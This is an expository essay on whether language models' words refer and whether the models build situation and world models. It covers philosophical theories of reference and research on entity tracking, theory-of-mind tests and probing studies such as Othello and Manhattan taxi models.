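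Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant kind of grounding is a connection to things in the world, but thinks they haven't solved the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a connection is evidence of understanding, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what it achieves if it isn't. One answer is that it could turn a record that one unknown thing is inside another into a record that a key is in a drawer. A network's situation model needs this connection to represent what Ana is talking about.

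### Chains of use in a community

Luke's only belief about Peano, apart from trivial ones such as that people call him "Peano", is that he proved incompleteness. Luke's message is false, but it would be true if a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, because his "Peano" would then refer to Gödel. The philosopher Saul Kripke used cases like this to argue against theories on which names refer in this way.

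Luke would still be talking about Peano even if everyone at the time had called both men "Georg Kreisel" and they had got the names we use only later. So a defender can't explain how Luke refers to Peano by saying that Luke can at least think of him as the man whose contemporaries called him "Peano".

On Kripke's alternative account, someone names a thing, and others pick up the name from earlier users. Luke's word refers to Peano because the chain of use leads back to Peano. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for substances. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

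Putnam also thought that ordinary speakers defer to experts. That is how someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still say something false about a beech.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a language model's lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent its words from referring. The texts it learns from have a history that connects the word "Peano" with the man, whether or not the model has access to that history. The important question is whether the model belongs to the community whose use of the word leads back to him. They don't claim to prove that it does. Belonging may require the model to intend, at least implicitly, to use the word as the community does. They leave this open but warn against requiring more of a model than of a small child.

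Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact is through a screen that shows him text and lets him type replies such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a person who presumably wants to get out, so a critic could say he can refer because he has intentions that a language model lacks.

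In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler argues that training doesn't connect a model to these chains at all, because it uses texts only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, a count of how often "and" occurs in Kant's books doesn't depend on the books meaning anything. Wheeler is replying to the philosopher Steffen Koch, who argued that a model's design plays the part that intention plays for people, by making the model use words as its training texts do.

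Unlike someone who only counts words, a language model goes on to use the words it learned from, in ways that depend closely on how people used them, so counting isn't a very good comparison. It is less clear whether this use continues the chain if the model doesn't intend it to.

Wheeler does think the model's outputs can be true or false. He and his son are both named Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's software sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although no employee has either man in mind. Wheeler thinks the purposes of the bank and the programmers make this possible. He argues that ChatGPT's outputs can similarly have meaning because its designers built it to produce true and relevant sentences.

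Wheeler also suggests that the model treats names rather like descriptions. If so, and a model had learned about Peano only from Luke's article, its word "Peano" would mean something like "the man who proved incompleteness", and would refer to Gödel rather than Peano.

The opposite worry is that chains of use make reference too easy. Søgaard points out that a model might learn only that capital letters often follow full stops. It would still be causally connected to its training text, but nobody would say it understood the text. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, since they discuss only whether a model's words refer. But then even if the words do refer, that is weak evidence that the model has a picture of the world.

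Even reference may require some internal organisation. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit a form of reference from human language but thinks that chains of use leave too much unexplained. A model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. If its output is about the city in Texas, something in its processing must connect that output to the chain of use for that city rather than the other.

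### Conceptual role and structural likeness

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes from *conceptual role*, the way a concept relates to other concepts. On their view, we can't determine whether a model's states have meaning from its architecture, training data and objective, but have to examine how the states relate to one another. Van Duijn and colleagues give *justice*, *prime number* and *quark* as examples of concepts that people don't ground directly in perception either.

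By this standard, a large language model's use of "Peano" could have more of the usual meaning than Luke's. Luke's concept of Peano has very few connections, while the model can connect the name with Turin, where Peano taught, and with logic, axioms and much else.

But conceptual role doesn't determine reference. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, "water" has the same role on both planets but refers to different things. Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference doesn't determine meaning. This is a reasonable defence of meaning, but it leaves open what, if anything, the model's "Peano" refers to.

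Perhaps structure can determine reference too. A network's states might be about things in the world because they preserve the structure of those things, as the marks on a map do. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a powerful objection to this kind of idea in a reply to Bertrand Russell.

Suppose a network has four states, which we label Peano, Turin, Gödel and Vienna. The first two are close together, as are the last two, and no other pair is close. This mirrors the fact that Peano worked in Turin and Gödel worked in Vienna. But we could also match the four states, in order, with a teaspoon, a saucer, a fork and a candle, and define a relation that holds only between the teaspoon and the saucer and between the fork and the candle. The network's structure mirrors this relation just as well.

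Nothing about cutlery is special. There are 4! = 24 ways to match four states with any four objects, and each gives a relation that fits. In general, if a relation R holds among n states and f matches each state with a different object, we can define a new relation R* by the rule

R*(f(x), f(y)) if and only if R(x, y).

If any relation is allowed, a match between a network's structure and something in the world shows only that the world contains enough things.

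Søgaard replies that Newman's objection doesn't apply to language models, because the measure of closeness between their internal states is fixed and because, by his definition, a world-model must use relations that people can recognise, such as distance in space. But a fixed measure inside the network still allows artificial relations among the cutlery. Requiring recognisable relations does rule them out, but if relations count only because people recognise them, then whether the model's states are about the world seems to depend on human interpreters again.

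Søgaard has a better answer, which uses work by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The system must use the relation among its states, the matching relation in the world must matter to the system, and the match must directly help explain the system's success. Peano's career helps explain why a model answers "Turin" when asked where Peano worked, but the cutlery doesn't. The philosopher Frances Egan has objected that which explanation is best depends partly on our practical interests, so it can't determine what a state represents.

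Shea's condition makes a structural theory much more plausible, but only because it also takes into account what the structure is for. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly think that structure can contribute to reference but isn't enough without causes and history. They allow a possible exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely of their logical relations.

If a language model's states line up with those of a network that has learned from images, Søgaard calls this *weak* referential semantics. Strong referential semantics would connect the model's states with the world itself. Two systems that match each other could both be wrong about the world, so their match alone can't be what connects either of them to Peano or a key.

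### Interpretation from outside

Daniel Dennett starts from behaviour. He holds that the most effective way to predict and explain what some systems do is to treat them as having beliefs, desires and goals, which he calls the *intentional stance* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). On this approach, a machine needs nothing further inside it for its beliefs to be real.

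A single sentence about Peano would be weak evidence that a chatbot has beliefs about him. But if the chatbot also gives his nationality, explains his axioms, avoids confusing him with Gödel and corrects itself when someone shows it that he didn't prove incompleteness, it would be natural to treat it as having such beliefs. The interpreter needs to attribute the mistakes that someone in the speaker's position would make, as with the man holding a martini glass. If she instead chose whatever reading makes the most sentences true, she would take Luke to be talking about Gödel.

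Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions for internally representing the world. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which also require dispositions to act, because it isn't clear that a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France, and then argue that these abilities are part of a connected network of mental states. They also hold that research into a model's internal mechanisms can't help us discover its mental states.

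Much of their defence responds to bad arguments on the other side. One is the inference that because a system completes text, it *only* completes text, which is close to the redescription fallacy. Another is that strange mistakes show that a system has no mind. Children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and we don't conclude that they have no thoughts.

These replies remove some reasons for doubt, but good performance can still mislead. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but was responding to unintended cues from people around him. Grzankowski (2024) uses this example in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* to argue that how a system produces its answers matters. When a child or a crow solves a problem, we know that its brain is similar to ours in relevant ways.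 We can't assume such a similarity in a language model, which has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

A follower of Dennett could reply that better behavioural tests exposed Hans, who failed when nobody he could see knew the answer. The longer a system keeps passing varied tests, the less plausible it is that the system relies on a trick. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that soon stops seeming to understand when people talk to it. But Freire and colleagues object that better performance might just make the illusion more convincing.

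In practice, evidence from tests can support evidence from internal mechanisms, and vice versa. The disagreement is about a system that passes every test in an unexpected way, for example by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table. If such a table has beliefs about Peano, then belief doesn't require an internal world-model, and if it doesn't, then the right behaviour isn't enough for belief.

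### Language games

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, which he called *language games*. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) draws on this idea and on the philosopher Robert Brandom's work to argue that nothing inside a language model can give its outputs meaning. On this view, meaning requires a practice in which people make commitments, ask each other for reasons and correct mistakes.

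If Luke says that Peano proved incompleteness, his teacher can challenge him, and he has to defend the claim or withdraw it. A chatbot may also output an apology and a correction when challenged, but on Fenoglio's account, only people judge whether its answer is correct and are accountable for it, and the answer's standing depends entirely on what people do with it. The output can be meaningful to a reader who uses it to learn about Peano, but the model has not made a claim about Peano.

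A better world-model wouldn't change this, because Fenoglio's requirement concerns the system's position in a practice, not its abilities. No behavioural test could show that the model has the right position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

Wittgenstein's discussion of rules helps explain why someone might accept this. In his example, a pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does well until he reaches 1,000. Then he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both the normal rule and a rule that changes at 1,000. If we say that he must have had the normal rule in mind, we need to explain what made it that rule rather than the other. On Fenoglio's reading, no fact about an isolated individual settles what counts as correct, so the standard has to come from a shared practice.

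The same problem arises for an internal map. A state that has always occurred when a key was in a drawer might represent a key, or "a key until next Tuesday and a spoon afterwards". Something has to determine which future uses would be mistakes.

The strongest objection is that such standards can exist without a social practice. A rat that has learned a maze may run to where the food used to be. It seems to represent the food's location wrongly, though no other rat corrects it. Teleosemantics can explain this error by the function of the rat's internal map, which is to guide it to food. A defender of the language-game view could answer that biological failure isn't the same as an error of meaning, but this seems to concede that the rat can have a world-model with content.

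Fenoglio's argument is more convincing about assertion and common ground. Geurts's commitment-based account implies that two parties share a commitment only if each can have commitments to the other. If a chatbot can't have commitments to a person, it can't have common ground with that person in this sense, however well it represents keys and drawers. But this doesn't show that the chatbot can't build a situation model.

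### When a world-model matters

Søgaard sorts the recent debate into five positions. Some people think language models have only syntax, or patterns in word order. Others think the models capture relations of meaning among words but not reference. Those who accept that models refer explain it by internal structure, chains of use, or human feedback that only chatbots receive. Søgaard's own view combines structure with external causes. He thinks structure is a natural explanation for colour words, because colours have an orderly pattern of similarities, and that chains of use explain names better.

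This combination seems right, at least for names. Luke's case shows that someone can refer to Peano with almost no accurate information about him. Understanding a story about Peano requires more, since a reader who can refer to him may still be unable to follow what he does in it.

A model might also have a world-model that people don't fully share. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could lead it to track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't match human concepts. The state behind its correct use of "key" might then represent something for which people have no word. They also ask what has the content in a system that uses tools and saved records. It might be the network, a part of the software around it, or the whole system over time.

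An internal world-model matters most on theories of conceptual role and structural likeness, where what a state is about depends largely on the relations among internal states. It also matters on theories of information and selection if its states carry information about the world, though the selection theory also requires that training kept them for that reason. For Dennett, it matters mainly through its effects on behaviour. It is largely irrelevant to the theory of chains of use, since words can refer without it, and to the language-game view, since no world-model can provide what that view requires.

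| Theory | What it requires | Verdict on a language model's "Peano" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A state that carries information about Peano | Probably yes on the weaker condition, doubtful on Dretske's |
| Selected function | Training kept the state because it carried that information | Plausible after training that rewards true answers |
| Chain of use | The model continues a use of the name that leads back to Peano | Yes if training is enough to join the chain, which is disputed |
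| Conceptual role | The right relations to other concepts | Much of the usual meaning, but reference stays open |
| Structural likeness | Relations among states that mirror relations in the world | Not from structure alone, because of Newman's objection |
| Interpretation | Behaviour that beliefs about Peano explain best | Plausible for a chatbot that answers consistently |
| Language games | A position in a practice of giving reasons and accepting correction | The model doesn't refer, but people can use its words to do so |

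## Tests of whether language models follow a described situation

Researchers can test whether a language model keeps track of what happens to a key in a story, whether or not the model's word "key" refers to keys. Suppose the key was the only thing in the blue box before Ana moved it to the drawer. The box is now empty, but Ana never says so in her message. A system asked what is in the box can't answer by repeating one of her sentences, so it has to work out how the move changed the situation. This is why a good test of situation building is *entity tracking*, which means keeping a correct record of where things are and what state they are in as a text describes changes.

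### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by up to twelve changes. Each change put an object into a box, took one out, or moved one to another box. The models then had to name the contents of a particular box. If Box 4 held only a bill and the bill was then removed, the right answer for Box 4 was "nothing".

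The researchers designed the boxes task after finding shortcuts in an earlier test about beakers of coloured liquid. In that test, 63% of the correct answers matched the starting state, so a system could get them right by ignoring every change. Other answers followed from a single instruction, such as "Drain the fourth beaker". The boxes task has no instruction like this. It also puts books, rocks and brains into boxes at random, so knowing where such things usually are doesn't help.

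Most of the models failed. GPT-3, which has 175 billion *parameters* (another word for weights), and two smaller models called Flan-T5 mostly repeated what a box had contained at the start. Only a version of GPT-3.5 consistently did better than guessing from the objects mentioned alongside the box. Even after seven changes to the same box, that model listed the contents exactly in more than a quarter of cases. It did worse when the text said to move "the contents" of a box without naming them, which is when a record of the situation matters most.

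Kim and Schuster suspected that GPT-3.5 did better because it had trained on a lot of computer code, where a programmer has to keep track of the values of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared pairs of models that differed mainly in extra training on code. The extra code usually helped, especially in larger models, while extra mathematics made little difference. One model with 7 billion parameters and no extra code correctly gave the contents of 98% of the boxes that hadn't changed and 4% of those that had. The best model in the study reached 65% on boxes that had changed.

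These are old models, and their scores may also reflect the nature of the task. A list of seven numbered boxes and a dozen instructions is more like a program than a story. Kim and Schuster had no trouble doing the task with the text in front of them, but they doubted that people could do it from memory.

### Tidying a room

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (August 2026), Karolina Drożdż and Micha Heilbron tested language models and people with short stories. In one story, Sophia puts a key into a basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then glances out of the window. The task is to say where the key is.

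The stories have five levels of complexity. At the first, one object goes into one place, and at the second it moves once. The third has two objects and three places, the fourth has three of each, and the fifth has four of each. Drożdż and Heilbron tested 48 people on only the first four levels, because the fourth had already proved hard in a pilot study. People had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

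People's accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth when they had to recall the object's location, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between two answers. Harder stories are also longer, but accuracy didn't depend significantly on how recently the story had mentioned the object, so the difficulty seems to come from the number of things to keep track of. These figures probably overstate people's accuracy a little, because the analysis left out anyone who got less than half of a task right (seven people for recall and five for the choice).

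Two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect at all five levels.

Drożdż and Heilbron also tested much smaller models, using probabilities instead of answers. In one story, Emma moves a wallet from a bag to a box. The researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence in which she later picks up the wallet from the box than to one in which she picks it up from the bag. In Pythia, a family of open models, the right sentence got the higher probability 53.5% of the time at 70 million parameters, barely better than chance, and 89.6% at 12 billion. Models reached the human level at 410 million parameters, which is over 400 times smaller than GPT-3.

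Scores depended heavily on the test method. Models with only pretraining did no better than chance on direct questions. Further training to follow instructions raised scores on direct questions by up to 52 points, but didn't improve scores on the probability comparison. So a model can fail a question about a story because it is bad at answering questions. Some of the early failures on the boxes task may have had a similar cause.

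A model might also succeed through word association, by putting keys in boxes because texts often describe them there. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented ones, such as a "pothlard", and with unlikely ones, such as a squid, a cathedral and happiness. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original, although no model can have learned from its training text where an invented object is usually kept. The researchers also generated the stories from templates with random names, objects and places, so the models are unlikely to have seen the stories before.

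These controls are good, but they don't rule out other shortcuts. The question is always where an object is, and in the sample stories the text states the answer, as when Sophia moves the key to the box. A system could answer by finding the last sentence that says where the key went, without working out that the basket is now empty. In at least three of the sample items for the probability comparison, the wrong sentence also names a place the story hasn't mentioned, so a model could get them right just by tending to repeat earlier words. The smallest model's poor score suggests that this shortcut isn't very easy to use, but it could explain some of the improvement in larger models.

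I would therefore be a misreading to take the 410-million-parameter result as showing that small models build full situation models.

The boxes task is still the better test of facts that a text leaves unstated. The comparison with people also needs care, because people read each story under time pressure and then answered from memory, while a model can attend to every earlier word as it answers.

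### Where David will look

A story can also describe people who are wrong about where things are. Since 1983, psychologists have tested whether children understand this with the *false belief task*, which children usually pass at about age four. In one version, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. Where will David look for it? The right answer is the garage, so the reader has to keep David's picture of the house separate from the true one. In a control version, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is the fridge.

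Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave 192 passages like this to Pythia and another open family, OLMo 2. Both developers had saved copies of the weights during training, so the researchers could see when each ability appeared. The researchers also asked plain questions about the story, such as where the wine was at the end and who moved it.

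In the best model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, accuracy rose earlier and higher on most of the plain questions than on questions about false beliefs. This order makes sense because a system can hardly work out what David missed without a record of what happened. The Pythia models, which had trained on far less text, stayed at chance at every size, so size alone wasn't enough.

But the best model followed the story inconsistently. After pretraining, it usually favoured "garage" when the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the", and "fridge" when it began "David goes to get the wine from the". Both sentences should end in "garage". Later training improved its completions of the second kind of sentence.

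Rivière and colleagues then asked about Marta, who moved the wine herself and always knows where it is. The model wrongly favoured the garage when the sentence said what Marta "thinks". Its answers about Marta also shifted towards the garage when David did not know she had moved the wine, as if she shared his false belief. The model could often complete a sentence about David's false belief correctly, but when asked who had first put the wine in the garage, a fact that helps explain that belief, it tended to name Marta instead of David.

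People share part of this pattern. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compared 41 open models with 613 people on the original passages. The word "thinks" also made people more likely to attribute a false belief, by about as much as it did in a typical model. This may be because we often say that someone "thinks" something when we suspect they are wrong. People answered 82.7% of the passages correctly, while the best models reached 74.5%. Nobody gave people the questions about Marta, so we don't know whether they would make the same mistakes.

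These models are all small by current standards. Researchers chose them because their weights, and in some cases their training data, are public. The models' mistakes show that a model can pass the standard false belief task while keeping a muddled record of the story, but they don't show that larger models do the same.

### Larger models

Results for the leading models have changed quickly. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Michal Kosinski, 2024) tested models on 40 new false belief tasks, written by a research assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis. To pass a task, a model had to get eight versions of it right, including versions in which nobody is mistaken. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

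Small changes to a story could still undo this success. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent. Anyone looking at it could then see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the bag were opaque. It seemed to be responding to a familiar kind of story rather than the one it was given.

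Ullman's examples have been public since 2023, so newer models might pass them because they appeared in the training data. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote new stories on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Models that produce a chain of reasoning before they answer handled the changes more reliably than models that don't. De Haan and colleagues think this is because these models find the right solution more consistently, not because they have a new way of reasoning about minds.

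GPT-5 is close to perfect on at least one standard task. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of four containers. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container where the character had left the object, and showed no sign of confusing the character's knowledge with its own information. People in the original experiment gave that container roughly 60% to 70%. They may not be mistaken, since people do sometimes look in odd places.

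Tests based on conversations are harder. In FANToM, a test from 2023, people join and leave a chat, and the model is tested on who knows what. Lukas Frei reran a fifth of it on newer models for *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023 on a strict measure that requires every answer about a piece of information to be right. In Frei's rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on this measure, and three other leading models scored above 60%. The human score was 87.5%.

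In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story, which is a real failure to track what each person knows. Other cases are less clear. In one item, Collin greets Nina as Elena, the name of someone who had heard about his family's New Year tradition. The model answered that Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition, and the test marked this wrong. Frei agreed with a reader that such answers might reflect a different but reasonable interpretation of the conversation.

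The human score also comes from the original study, which used all the items and graded them differently, so the 20-point gap is approximate. FANToM was public long before GPT-5.5 came out, so the model may have been trained on its items, which would make the true gap larger. Newer models may do better.

Some tests require a model to use what it works out about other minds. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, a model could let him see it there, send him away and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat people, but its success rate varied more than people's did between settings, such as a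 hospital and a wedding. False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones for people and for every model.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths about what the player would do next. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each program and outscored people, though they had only three seconds for each choice. Memorising a false belief story, such as one about a bag of popcorn, would not help in this game, so the result is better evidence than another correct answer to a false belief question. But it is evidence about predicting an opponent, which a player can do without understanding anything the opponent says.

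### Right answers and wrong records

A model can answer one question about a story correctly and still be wrong about other parts of it. Suppose Bob leaves the room and Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket. A model might correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly answer that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested for such mistakes by asking models to write out what each character in a story believes. The best model scored about 62% on a measure that penalises both missing beliefs and wrong ones. Models had particular trouble working out which facts each character had access to.

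That score is hard to interpret. Another language model wrote most of the reference lists, after the researchers had checked its work against human lists for 21 stories. A model could also lose marks for leaving out a belief that it would have reported correctly if asked. Most people who follow a story easily would probably leave some out too if they had to list every belief.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for the same inference in two ways. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, matched people's judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. A model with a single record of what a character wants and believes should be able to use it for both tasks. People are sometimes inconsistent in this way too, so one such failure doesn't show that a system has no record at all.

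Nearly all these tests are about characters or opponents, not the person talking to the model. PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* describes an exception. Researchers told 24 models things like "I believe that humans only use 10% of our brain" and tested whether the models would acknowledge that the speaker believed it. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models often corrected the speaker instead of acknowledging the belief.

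In this test, the models, which are no longer the newest, often answered a question about the speaker as if it were a question about the world. This apparent failure to model the speaker may be partly a result of training, since developers reward chatbots for correcting mistakes. A chatbot that tells a user she is wrong about the brain has responded to what she said she believes. The test doesn't show whether the models had no record of her belief or had one and didn't use it.

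## What is found inside language models

A model that answers "drawer" when asked where the key is may have kept a record of the key's location, or it may just have found the last sentence that mentions the key. Researchers can often tell which by examining the network's internal activity. They can record every number in that activity, change any of them and run the same text again, which nobody can do with a human brain.

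### Probes and interventions

The usual tool is a *linear probe*. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network's activity records that the key is in the drawer. They run many texts through the network, some with the key in the drawer and some with it elsewhere, and save the vector x that the network computes at a chosen point. An algorithm then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

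w · x + b

is positive for the drawer texts and negative for the others. To work out w · x, multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the results. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers. With only three, x might be (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), the weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b −1.0. The score is then 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the probe's output is "drawer". If it also gets new texts right, the activity carries this information in a form that a simple sum can extract.

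A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, warn that a probe for politicians may instead detect politics, or just people, if the researchers choose their contrasting examples badly. A probe may also detect information that the network contains but doesn't use, much as a radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand even though the child doesn't use her bones to know her age.

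An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers can push the activity along it or against it. If they weaken "drawer" and strengthen "box", and the network then predicts that Ben will open the box, the record probably affects its output. They should also try a random change of the same size, because almost any large enough disturbance will alter a network's output.

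### Othello without a board

The best-known interventions involve the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps, so one move can change squares far away. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They didn't give it the board or the rules, and there are far too many possible games to memorise, but it learned to predict legal moves. They could recover the state of the board from the model's internal activity, though only with nonlinear probes. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board.

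Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes also work if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which is what the network records. Earlier linear probes had been trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. A black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" on every turn, so no fixed direction in the network's activity stands for black. Using one linear probe per square, Nanda and colleagues read the whole board with near-perfect accuracy. When they changed a square from "mine" to "empty" in the network's activity, the predicted moves changed to match.

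This is strong evidence that the network keeps a record that preserves the structure of the board and affects what the network does. The record lasts only as long as the game, so it is more like a situation model than a world-model. The weights outlast the game and update the record after each move, but the way they do this seems to be less tidy than the rules of Othello. Beckmann and Queloz describe preliminary evidence that the network relies on many local rules, such as one that applies only when someone has just played on A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a certain state.

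The training games also matter a great deal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared a model trained on randomly generated games with one trained on championship games. They sometimes replaced a model's move with a different legal one. The model trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most legal moves, so a model trained only on their games has little evidence about what happens after the moves they avoid.

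Researchers have also found representations of real places and times inside language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, people and works through Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to read coordinates and dates from the models' activations. The probes also worked for names they hadn't been trained on. The main result is weaker evidence than the Othello interventions, because a probe could read off the positions of Lyon and Geneva even if the model didn't use them when asked for directions.

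### Taxis in Manhattan

The same study by Vafa and colleagues is the best-known evidence that a model can predict well without a coherent map. They trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions had a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "N, NW, E". Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random ones. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, and probes recovered the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

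But legal moves are weak evidence that a model has an internal map. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, a program with no information about the board could pick a column at random, and its move would be legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a harder test. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, any legal continuation of one should also be legal for the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-route model's output, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. They also tested detours by forcing the shortest-route model to take its least likely legal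 turn. When they did this 1% of the time, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random routes and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the model's activity at each intersection to get a vector for that intersection, then used these vectors to "teleport" the taxi. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they subtracted the vector for its actual position and added the vector for another intersection that was also one turn away but needed a different turn. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It did so in 8% of cases when they used the vectors of random intersections, and never without an edit.

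The vectors also contain information about the streets. When the researchers put the vector for one intersection into the network and then gave the network a turn, the vector that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. So the model has a good map and uses it. Its mistakes come from errors in tracking its position. It has vectors for more than 4,500 intersections in a fairly small space, so many overlap. On long rides, the signal for the true position can weaken until the wrong intersection becomes the most active. The test rides were much longer than the training rides, starting a median of 32 moves from the destination instead of 9. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

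A driver with a perfect map who sometimes mistakes 43rd Street for 44th will also try to make impossible turns. A map reconstructed from those turns would look absurd, even though the driver's own map was correct.

This defence doesn't cover the models trained on shortest or slightly varied routes, for which the original conclusion looks right. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections from the activity of the model trained on random routes, but only 13% and 17% from the activity of the other two.

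### Kepler and Newton

Predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing about gravity. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, to see whether it would generalise as if it already had Newton's law, which says that the force is proportional to

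m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. It did not. A program that searches for formulas found a different law behind the model's answers for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the model received its data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated random vectors, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. A model needs accurate distances to work out a force that depends on them.

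Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions the models could use. Two are enough for Newton's method, since over a short time Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

Here r(t) is the planet's position at time t. The first two terms give where it would be if it kept moving in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity, which causes the acceleration a. When a model could use only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). When it could use the last 100, the fit for the force dropped to about 0.9, but the fit for the dimensions of the ellipse rose to 0.998.

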